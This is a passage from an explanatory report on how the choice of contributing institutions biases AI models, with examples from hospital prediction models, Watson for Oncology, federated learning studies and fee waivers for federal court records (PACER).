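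Splitting the data by patient shows that the model hasn't merely memorized individual histories. But it doesn't show how the model would perform at an unfamiliar hospital, because each hospital's coding, test ordering and staffing affect the records of both its training and test patients. In the example of 100 hospitals, such a test would have missed the error at the non-contributors.

Epic could estimate how much Comet's performance drops at a new health system by holding out whole organizations. Cosmos included 310 health systems when Waxler and colleagues trained Comet, so Epic could have trained on 279 and kept 31 for testing. The estimate would be the drop in AUC and calibration between new patients at the 279 and patients at the 31. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs validation and calibration in local settings, in unfamiliar workflows and within clinically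 important groups of patients.

The missing test matters most to health systems that joined Cosmos after Epic assembled Curiosity's training data, which end on 16 April 2025. If a longer-standing member tests Curiosity on its older records, the results will look too good because about nine in ten of the eligible patients will have been in the training data. It would need to test on patients it first saw after the April 2025 cut-off.

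Epic limits Cosmos tools to contributors, so a hospital that runs other software gets none of Curiosity's predictions, useful or wrong.

### Does a drop elsewhere show selection bias?

Many statisticians and clinical researchers would expect most of these drops even if nobody had selected the contributors. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 article by Van Calster and others that Wong and colleagues cite, argues that a prediction model's performance always depends on where and when people use it. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, how they measure things and how they define diseases, and all of this changes over time. A model trained on a random sample of hospitals would still do better at some than at others, and Lasko and Strobl argue that developers should expect a loss whenever they move a model to a new site.

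The sepsis studies support this view. The second version of Epic's model had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, even though each had fine-tuned it on its own patients, so a lack of local data can't be the only reason for the differences. A poor result at one hospital that gave no data is therefore weak evidence of selection bias. Selection may still cause some drops in performance, though, and the right fix depends on the cause. Recruiting more rural hospitals helps if the training data includes too few of them, but it won't help much if each hospital needs its own calibration.

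To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare contributors with non-contributors of the same type, using the same definition of the outcome. It would also help to set aside some willing hospitals before training. Suppose a developer has three groups of small rural hospitals with similar patients:

1. The first group contributed training data, and the model's AUC on their new patients is 0.80.
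2. The second group also agreed to contribute, but the developer picked them at random to be left out of training. Their AUC is 0.77.
3. The third group never contributed, and their AUC is 0.73.

The difference of 0.03 between the first two groups is the usual drop in performance at an unfamiliar hospital, since the willing hospitals the model learned from were chosen at random. The further 0.04 between the second and third groups comes from whatever distinguishes hospitals that contribute data from those that don't. If the developer also recorded why each hospital in the third group contributed no data, it could compare those that refused with those that nobody asked.

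This comparison can miss part of the bias. In the example of 100 hospitals, the model was equally wrong at the community hospitals that contributed and at those that didn't, so comparing them would show no difference. To detect this kind of error, the developer would have to retrain the model with each type of hospital in its true proportion and see whether the errors shrink at the same test hospitals.

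The published evidence doesn't allow either comparison. The intensive care databases contain only hospitals that shared their records. The sepsis tests took place mostly at university health systems and other large hospitals with researchers to run them, so small hospitals without research staff are missing from the tests and from much of the training data.

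## Do models copy the habits of the institutions that contribute?

Medical models copy the habits of contributing institutions because their training labels mostly record what clinicians ordered, diagnosed or prescribed. A model can copy contributors' treatment preferences and their recording conventions. It can also learn to recognize which hospital a record came from and use that as a substitute for signs of disease. Tests on new patients from the same institutions usually don't reveal either problem, and a model that relies on the hospital's identity can even look more accurate in those tests than one that doesn't.

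### Labels as records of practice

During training, a model learns to predict a label, the answer attached to each record. Developers usually take labels from diagnosis codes, test results, prescriptions or doctors' reports. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 116 studies and listed poor labelling and biased referrals among the main sources of bias in health records. They cite an algorithm that used past healthcare spending to predict who would need care. Black patients had used less care, so the algorithm gave priority to affluent White patients.

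A model can pick up a hospital's testing habits from its records. In an invented example, two hospitals each see 1,000 older emergency patients, and at each hospital 80 have heart damage. Hospital A tests everyone and finds all 80. Hospital B tests only the 200 patients with chest pain and finds 50, so its records list the other 30 as healthy.

If only hospital B contributes data, the model learns that older patients without chest pain don't have heart damage, although about 4 percent of them do. Testing the model at hospital A would reveal the mistake, but testing it on new patients from hospital B would not, because that hospital misses the same kind of patient again.

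The order for the test can also mislead the model. At hospital B, a quarter of the patients whom doctors send for the test have heart damage, so a model that sees the order before the result learns to treat the order as a sign of heart damage. At hospital A, every patient has an order and only 8 percent have heart damage, so a model that relied on the order would overestimate the risk there about threefold.

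Medical images also contain traces of what doctors did. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays showing a chest drain and 0.770 on those without one. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so the network worked better on patients who had already been diagnosed. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) similarly found that a model that handles both text and images relied partly on pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays.

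External validation may miss this kind of error. If the new hospital also drains collapsed lungs before taking many of its X-rays, the model will do well there too, even though it will still be least useful for undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

Institutions also follow different recording conventions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But the software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays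 also counted a case whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two datasets used.

A model trained on the Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from the same hospital and 0.717 on those from NIH. Its calibration was much worse at NIH, where the actual rate of pneumonia rose by only about half a percentage point when the predicted risk rose by 10 points. A looser labelling rule can therefore distort calibration more than AUC. Zech and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the labels and how much from the patients.

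### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology, IBM's treatment adviser for cancer doctors, is the main example of software built around one centre's preferences. Its knowledge came mostly from American national guidelines and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026). Machine learning played a limited part, so Watson differs from models that learn mainly from patients' records, but the centre's specialists still helped define the right treatment for patients elsewhere.

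Watson sorted each patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Researchers measured agreement, the share of patients whose doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson supported. Wu and colleagues reviewed 26 such studies from five countries. The table gives one breast cancer study from each country.

| Country | Patients | Agreement with Watson |
|---|---|---|
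| India | 638 | 93% |
| United States | 88 | 87.9% |
| Thailand | 126 | 59.5% |
| China | 1,977 | 56% |
| South Korea | 95 | 23.2% |

The studies covered different patients and counted agreement differently, so these figures can't be used to rank the countries. In a Chinese study of lung cancer, agreement was 85 percent if "for consideration" options counted and 35 percent if only "recommended" ones did. Agreement also varied within countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported 91 percent for 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital, while another Chinese study reported 11.9 percent for 42 patients with stomach cancer.

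Some of the disagreement came from differences in drug availability. Among 102 Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer, Watson and the doctors agreed in 27.5 percent of cases. Two-fifths of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs not yet available in China. In a slightly larger share, Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug and the doctors preferred a combination, which is a difference in practice.

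In South Korea, agreement between Watson and doctors on metastatic bowel cancer fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent after the health system began paying for newer biologic drugs. The doctors switched to them, but Watson kept recommending the older treatments. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to this lag, so it is not evidence that Watson was copying New York's habits.

None of these figures separates Memorial Sloan Kettering's influence from that of the national guidelines. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese study of 1,977 patients, where doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to Watson departing from those guidelines. Some of the departures may reflect the centre's preferences, but others could be errors or outdated advice. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where the centre's practice was known to differ from the guidelines.

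Doctors could also adopt preferences built into Watson. In the American study, breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 80.8 percent of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5 to 87.9 percent once they saw the advice. This may have improved their decisions, since it brought them closer to the specialists, but any preference built into the software would have spread the same way.

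The rate at which doctors agreed with Watson doesn't show whether its advice would have helped or harmed patients. A few studies looked at survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer. Those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest.

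The patients whose doctors departed from Watson's advice may have been sicker to begin with, which could explain why that result appears to favour Watson. Wu and colleagues raise this problem about a similar study of bowel cancer, in which patients with advanced disease survived for less time and were less likely to receive the treatment Watson supported. Showing harm or benefit would require comparing similar patients whose doctors did and did not use Watson.

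### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also do well by identifying where a patient was treated. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that produced an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system, probably because hospitals use different equipment and process their images differently.

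The hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia, because Mount Sinai's rate was almost 30 times that of NIH. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays from both by hospital alone, ignoring the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is this high because in about 73 percent of the pairs it compares, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH. In most of the remaining pairs, both X-rays came from the same hospital, and these ties count as half right.

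A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, because the hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help to rank patients within that hospital. The AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

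| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the model scored on their own patients. In Indiana, every model trained on unequal rates did worse than the balanced one. A developer who tested only on contributors would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is large in every row except the balanced one.

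Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, found the same weakness in models that read tissue slides. They studied six types of cancer in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples from many institutions. Networks identified the institution that submitted a slide with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only clinical details, such as the patient's age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623. The networks therefore probably recognized institutions more by how their laboratories stain and scan tissue than by differences in their patients.

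Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and their tumours, including genetic mutations and survival. They divided the slides into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third. They divided the slides in two ways. The first spread each institution's slides across all three parts. The second kept all of an institution's slides in the same part, so that no network was tested on an institution it had trained on.

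With the first method, the networks could predict 56 features. With the second, AUC fell for 51 of these, and the networks could no longer predict 20. AUC for patients' genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. It changed little for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as the type of breast tumour.

The University of Chicago was the only institution in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained partly on its slides more often labelled its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry, though the test included only three such patients. Keeping institutions separate between training and testing can also hide a real biological pattern that appears at only one of them, so some of the lost accuracy may have reflected real biology.

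### Do newer models still recognize the hospital?

The networks in these experiments are now old. Many newer pathology tools use foundation models, large networks that developers train on many unlabelled tissue images and then adapt to particular tasks. Their output still shows which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on images from five centres. Simple classifiers using the models' output identified the centre with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, and were less accurate at identifying the type of cancer.

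A benchmark published in June 2026 covered 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres. The source hospital could be identified from the models' output with 88 to 98 percent accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that helped build the benchmark. In one case, a model confidently classified malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital that it associated with healthy tissue.

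A model can recognize which hospital an image came from and still detect cancer very well. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined whether models place an image closer to the same kind of tissue from another centre or to a different kind of tissue from its own centre. Two of the 20 models they examined, CONCH and Hibou-L, separated tumour from normal tissue with about 97 percent accuracy. But the centre mattered more than the tissue for 22.5 percent of images in CONCH and 99.3 percent in Hibou-L. Models in which the tissue mattered more also lost less accuracy when the researchers tested them for shortcuts.

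A model's ability to recognize which hospital a slide came from isn't in itself a sign of selection bias. Grisi and colleagues included a model trained on ordinary images rather than tissue slides, and the hospital could also be identified from its output with 91 percent accuracy. The differences between hospitals are in the slides, so adding more contributors would not remove them.

The harm comes when a contributor's identity also predicts the disease. Grisi and colleagues give the example of one institution that contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. Consent can create this pattern if a cancer centre agrees to share its slides but the general hospital that would have supplied both kinds of tissue does not. The same pattern arises if nobody asks the general hospital.

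*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports training seven foundation models to match images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners, to make them less sensitive to the laboratory. On an index where 1 means that the tissue always outweighs the hospital, their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 before this training and from 0.84 to 0.91 after it. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines and found that the AUC stayed largely stable but the calibration changed with the scanner.

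## Does federated learning remove the bias?

Federated learning does not remove selection bias, because the shared model still learns only from the institutions that join. It can reduce the bias if it attracts institutions that would never send out copies of their records. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, hoped that projects like theirs would "break the data silos", meaning the collections of records that hospitals keep to themselves. Whether a federation has reduced the bias depends on which institutions the organizers invited, which joined, and how well the model works at those that stayed out.

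### Twenty institutions and a COVID-19 model

Dayan and colleagues trained EXAM, a model that uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need 24 and 72 hours after reaching an emergency department. The chip company Nvidia organized the project, which recruited 20 institutions in Asia, Europe and the Americas between March and May 2020 and published the model by the end of October. The institutions prepared 16,148 cases and kept their records on site. Because they were subject to many different regulators, agreeing to pool the cases would probably have taken much longer.

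Each institution also trained a local model on its own cases. On new patients from the same institution, the local models had an average AUC of 0.795 for the 24-hour prediction, compared with 0.920 for EXAM. On patients from all the institutions, the local models averaged 0.667.

Five of the 20 institutions belonged to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group that had built an earlier version of the model. Most of the others were university hospitals or national research centres, and none was in Africa. The researchers rescaled every institution's measurements using averages from Mass General Brigham's patients, and used the same averages to fill in any measurement an institution had never recorded.

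Dayan and colleagues then tested EXAM at three hospitals that had supplied no training data, two of them on islands off the Massachusetts coast. The average AUC for the 24-hour prediction was 0.944, higher than at the contributing sites, so the test found no participation gap. But all three belong to Mass General Brigham, so they may share protocols and record-keeping with the five that trained the model. Their patients may also have been easier to predict. At one of the three, nobody died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours.

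*Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* describes a model trained at three Hong Kong hospitals and tested on scans from mainland China and Germany, though the whole study had only 132 patients.

EXAM could also reproduce its contributors' treatment practices, as a model trained on pooled data can. Its labels recorded the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic many patients got high-flow oxygen as a precaution. Dayan and colleagues warn that this practice could skew the predictions.

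### The brain tumour federation

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger federation, which trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, on MRI scans. The study used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites had supplied a public dataset that the researchers used to train a starting model, 49 trained the model on their own patients' scans, and six took no part in training.

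This federation reached well beyond the usual academic centres in rich countries. Its co-authors work at institutions in countries including Nigeria, Egypt, Ecuador, Colombia and India. A site could join if it had suitable data and approval from its ethics board.

Pati and colleagues scored the model by how well its outlines overlapped with those drawn by experts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The starting model averaged 0.66 on new patients from the contributing institutions. The table shows how much the final model improved on the starting model.

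| Part of the tumour | Gain on contributors' new patients | Gain at the six held-out sites |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour (where dye leaks from damaged vessels) | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core (the part surgeons target) | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, including swelling | 16% | 16% |

The held-out sites gained as much as the contributors for the whole tumour but less for the two smaller parts. Each gain is relative to the starting model's score on that group of patients, so these figures don't measure a participation gap. If the starting model already did better at the held-out sites, they could still have the higher final score despite a smaller gain.

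All six sites had agreed to join, but the researchers held them out because they expected delays. One of them was the American College of Radiology, which supplied scans from a clinical trial run at many hospitals. The test therefore covers willing institutions that were slow to start, and the model might do worse at sites without the staff or scanners to join. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, a follow-up to this project, notes that such models still struggle at unseen hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data.

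Adding institutions did not always improve the model. Pati and colleagues had trained an earlier version on 2,471 cases from 35 sites. The final model had more than twice the data but was not significantly better on scans from held-out sites. They suggest that the earlier version had little room to improve because its errors were already about as large as the differences between experts. Combining the local models of the four largest contributors also worked about as well as the final model, though all four began from the public starting model and may have benefited from the variety in its training data.

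### Measuring the participation gap

The participation gap takes its name from Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, who separated two ways in which a federated model can do worse after training:

- out-of-sample gap = error on contributors' new data − error on contributors' training data
- participation gap = error on non-contributors' data − error on contributors' new data

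To measure both, they held out some clients entirely, for example a fifth, and then a fifth of each remaining client's data. They did this for six image and text tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent and the participation gap in percentage points. The last column shows the gap when they pooled the contributors' data and trained one model in the ordinary way.

| Task | Contributors' new data | Non-contributors' data | Participation gap | Gap with pooled training |
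|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pictures in 10 categories | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Pictures in 100 categories | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Text by Shakespeare | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Posts on the website Stack Overflow | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Pooled and federated training left gaps of similar size, so the gaps came from whose data was missing and hardly depended on where the data was kept. Some of the gaps look small but are large relative to the original error rate. For handwritten digits, the error rate nearly tripled, from 0.4 percent to 1.1 percent, on the writing of people who had contributed no data.

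The accuracy gap between contributors and non-contributors tended to shrink as more clients took part. When Yuan and colleagues spread a fixed amount of data over more clients, accuracy rose for both groups. They suggest that organizers could publish the gap to persuade others to join.

The researchers held these clients out of the same datasets, so the contributors were a fair sample of all clients. When contributors are a fair sample, the training data resemble the whole population more closely as more clients join. In the example of 100 hospitals, where the riskier community hospitals were less likely to contribute, having ten times as many hospitals join at the same rates did not change the error. The gaps in the table therefore show the effect of missing clients at random, and the gaps could be larger for institutions that choose to stay out.

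Many experiments would not detect a participation gap. Researchers often simulate a federation by dividing a standard dataset among invented clients, giving each a different mix of categories, such as more cats and fewer dogs. Yuan and colleagues found almost no gap with this method, because every client's cat images come from the same pool. The gap reappeared when they assigned similar-looking images to the same client. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that most used invented clients and fewer than 10 percent tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for.

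### Event models at three academic centres

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring these gaps with real hospitals. It covers 122,251 intensive care patients from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine (also in the Chicago area) and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV. A generative event model learns to predict the next entry in a patient's record, such as a laboratory order or a transfer between wards. Epic's Comet and Curiosity work similarly. Burkhart and colleagues used what the model had learned to predict 12 outcomes after the first day in hospital, including death and the need for a ventilator.

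They first trained a model at each centre and tested it at all three. Each centre served in turn as contributor and non-contributor, so differences between centres in how hard patients were to predict cancel out. The event models had an average AUC of 0.810 on new patients from the centre they were trained on and 0.785 at the other two, a drop of 0.025. The drop was 0.079 for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, and 0.077 for logistic regression.

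The event models may have had an advantage in this comparison. Burkhart and colleagues describe fitting the last step, which turns the model's summary of a patient into a prediction, on each centre's own training patients. If so, a hospital that gave no data would need enough labelled records of its own to get the smaller drop.

Federated training came close to pooled training, with an AUC 0.011 to 0.024 lower after 10 rounds of federated averaging. But neither method helped the centres much. Pooling raised the average AUC of the best event models from 0.810 to only 0.816, and the better of two federated averaging methods changed each centre's AUC by −0.008 to +0.001 compared with the centre's own model.

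Federated learning helped when a centre had few records. Burkhart and colleagues trained each centre's local model on only part of its data and compared it with a federated model trained only at the other two centres. The federated model usually performed better when the local model had very few records. Local models caught up at roughly 3,000 training patients, and the smallest of the three centres had about 15,000.

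A hospital that treats a few hundred intensive care patients a year might therefore gain a lot from such a model, but the study can't show how well it would work there. All three centres are academic, and experts had already translated their records into a common format. The researchers also used the Boston records to set the model's vocabulary, including the cut-offs that sort each test result into one of ten bands, and acknowledge that this choice may have affected the centres differently. The estimated drop of 0.025 is between large teaching hospitals that were willing to share, and it could be much larger at a rural hospital that orders fewer tests and keeps sparser records.

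### Small hospitals in federations

In recent federations that include small sites, those sites gained the most. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) covers 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals, the smallest with 86. Compared with local training, federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The large gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

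*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) used blood counts from 25 centres in a large trial in England. Federated training improved the AUC at 24 of them, with the largest gains at centres whose own models were weakest. All 25 had already joined the trial, so the result can't show whether federated learning attracts centres that are reluctant to share.

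A shared model can have a large gain over local training and still perform poorly. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) tested federations of 3 to 50 sites on patients from outside clinics. The gain over local models grew from 0.041 to 0.097 as the federation expanded. But with 50 sites the shared model's AUC was only 0.597, slightly below the 0.603 it reached with 10. Subtracting the gain puts the local models at about 0.50 with 50 sites, no better than chance.

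### When another hospital makes the model worse

Adding institutions can also make a model worse. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital, then on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, and tested both versions on new patients from the two hospitals. They split the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group. Four public datasets and nine labels gave 108 combinations.

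Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations (43 percent), even though the model had then trained on X-rays from both hospitals in the test. Some of the benefit in the other combinations came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues kept the number of images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered it in 51 percent of cases.

Their explanation is the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia models. Pneumonia appears in 6.8 percent of the Boston X-rays and 1.3 percent of the NIH X-rays, so a model that uses the shortcut becomes more accurate for Boston patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, and less accurate for Boston patients without it and NIH patients with it. Accuracy shifted this way in 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse.

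Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped them detect pneumonia, perhaps because an enlarged heart is easier to see and the model relies less on shortcuts. Compton and colleagues also tried discarding images until both hospitals had the same rate of disease. This often helped, but sometimes the model still did worse than one trained on data from a single hospital.

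The X-ray study pooled its images, but a federation could learn the same shortcut, because the difference in disease rates does not depend on where the images are stored. Federated averaging can also leave a member worse off than training alone. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), the standard shared models did worse on a hospital's patients than that hospital's own model, although the hospitals' own models failed on other hospitals' patients.

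*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the same trade-off as Donahue and Kleinberg's theory, between having more records and having records that resemble the hospital's own patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records that differ from its future patients by 0.1 on some scale, and it adds 9,000 records that differ by 0.5. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the difference for the combined data is the weighted average, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. The hospital now has ten times as many records, but the combined data differ from its future patients by nearly five times as much. For the measures of difference the paper uses, the true figure can be lower than this average but not higher.

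Shen and colleagues propose measuring how much a candidate hospital's records differ from the target hospital's before adding them. They tested the idea by predicting deaths in the eICU database, where one hospital had used all its own records and could borrow from 11 others, with no guarantee that any would improve its predictions. In a later study of eICU and MIMIC-IV, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan and Shen, 2026), extra sources sometimes helped and sometimes hurt particular groups of patients, and many intuitive ways of choosing sources were unreliable. Combining new data with recalibration worked better than either alone.

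Choosing partners by their similarity to the target hospital could create its own selection bias. If the target is a large teaching hospital, the rule favours other teaching hospitals over small rural ones, even rural ones that want to join. The resulting model may be the best one for the teaching hospital but work poorly for the rural hospitals that later buy it.

### Who can join now

Federated learning removes the need to send records elsewhere, but an institution still has to meet other conditions. Each site in the brain tumour federation needed ethics approval and patients with four specific kinds of MRI scan. It also had to satisfy its own security officers, appoint a technical lead and outline tumours according to a shared protocol. In a survey of the sites that trained the model, 88 percent had used a dedicated workstation. Pati and colleagues call the coordination "a huge roadblock"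 for future studies unless software takes over much of it. A hospital without research staff is likely to find these conditions harder to meet than a university hospital.

It is also unclear how many institutions joined a federation after refusing to share their records. According to Burkhart and colleagues, most published studies of federated learning in healthcare are simulations at a single institution. The researchers in such a study already hold all the records, so none of the simulated members is an institution that withheld its data. Burkhart and colleagues could compare federated with pooled training only because their own three centres let them pool the data.

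Better ways of combining updates can correct for member hospitals that miss some training rounds, but as Morishita points out, hospitals that never enrolled are a separate problem. An organizer could find out how much federated learning helps with that problem by asking every eligible institution for its records, then asking those that refuse whether they would train on site instead, and recording each answer. Neither Dayan and colleagues nor Pati and colleagues report how many institutions they approached or how many declined.

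## Which court records reach legal AI, and where does it err?

Legal AI depends on court records that judges chose to write and publishers chose to collect, so some courts and kinds of cases are much better represented than others. Researchers have documented refusals to share records by American federal courts, whereas most of the medical evidence shows only that a hospital's data are missing. But when a federal court refuses a researcher free access, anyone who can pay may still buy its records.

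### Fees and waivers in the federal courts

The federal courts provide their case files through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), an online system that charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 a document. It holds docket sheets, which list each step in a case, and the documents that lawyers and judges file. In *Free PACER* (2023), Gelbach explains that users can't search the text of these documents, so a researcher who wants every case about police immunity must buy many files to find them. PACER contains more than a billion documents. Even if each were one page long, a full copy would cost about $100 million. One research team paid more than $100,000 for just the docket sheets of cases filed in 2016.

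The price of electronic court records will rise to 12 cents a page for five years from 1 January 2027, to help pay for a new case-management system, according to *Electronic Public Access Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (Edwards, 2026). Users with small bills pay nothing, and the limit for this exemption will rise from $30 to $40 a quarter. That covers 300 pages now and 333 after the change, which is enough to follow a lawsuit but far too few to train a model. In June 2026, two senators introduced a bill to make access free, according to Fix the Court (2026).

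Fees are less of an obstacle for companies. Fewer than 2 percent of accounts generate more than 88 percent of PACER's revenue, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Electronic Public Access Public User Group Meeting* (2025). Gelbach guesses that the biggest payers include the three main legal databases, Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. Academics accounted for only 3 percent of PACER use in 2015.

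University researchers can ask for a fee waiver, but courts have treated similar requests very differently. At a workshop that Gelbach organized in 2015, one scholar reported being unable to get waivers from more than 35 of the 94 federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. Alexander Reinert wanted to re-examine 23 district courts that the judiciary's research centre had studied, and got waivers from 15. Only one court, the Southern District of Texas, withheld a waiver from researchers studying consumer bankruptcy.

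The best-documented refusal came from Massachusetts. In July 2020 two professors at Plymouth State University, Chantalle Forgues and Daniel Lee, asked New England's federal district courts for free docket sheets, complaints and petitions, planning to download them with a computer program. Every court they asked agreed except Massachusetts, whose chief judge wrote that the software posed an unacceptable risk to the court's system. The professors replied that large law firms and universities used the same program every day, and had used it on that court's system for more than seven years. Their request for reconsideration was still pending when Gelbach wrote. Nearly half of New England's people live in Massachusetts, so the refusal left a large gap in the planned dataset.

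Some courts refuse waivers for reasons that have little to do with the project. One judge cited a long-standing policy against granting them for research. At a 2015 meeting on court data, another judge opposed wider access to PACER because searchable records could expose judges to unfair pressure, and mentioned a news story that had embarrassed a colleague. Australian data custodians had similar concerns about their organizations' reputations. If courts with unusual records are the most likely to refuse, their data are missing not at random, which is the hardest kind of gap to correct. Nobody has tested whether courts that refuse waivers decide cases differently from those that grant them.

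### The current procedure and its conditions

Researchers who want records from one court now apply to that court, while those who want records from several send a single form to the Administrative Office, the judiciary's support agency. On this form, PACER's *Application for Multi-Court Exemption*, applicants select the courts and state whether a program will do the downloading, which was the point in dispute in Massachusetts. The form has not made decisions uniform, since Gelbach notes that each district court still decided for itself after the judiciary introduced it.

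Before granting a fee waiver, courts must find that the researcher needs it to avoid an unreasonable burden and that the project is scholarly and limited in scope, according to guidance from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of California. Applicants must also promise not to sell the data, transfer it, use it commercially or post it online. In September 2025, for example, the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina gave Professor Stefan Savage a year of free access to study how generative AI affects the integrity of legal documents, but barred him from sharing the files (*In Re*, 2025). Even a researcher with waivers from all 94 courts could not publish the records as a training dataset or sell a tool built on them.

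Developers who can't afford PACER therefore rely on free collections, which also have gaps. The judiciary posts opinions on a government website, GovInfo, but only from courts that take part. RECAP, an archive hosted by the non-profit Free Law Project, holds documents that PACER users have bought. It also draws some docket information from electronic feeds, and each court decides whether to offer a feed and which documents to announce in it. Gelbach points out that nobody has a general way to measure how representative RECAP is. Because its documents come from users' purchases, RECAP probably has more of the cases that interest journalists and well-funded lawyers.

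### What reaches the commercial databases

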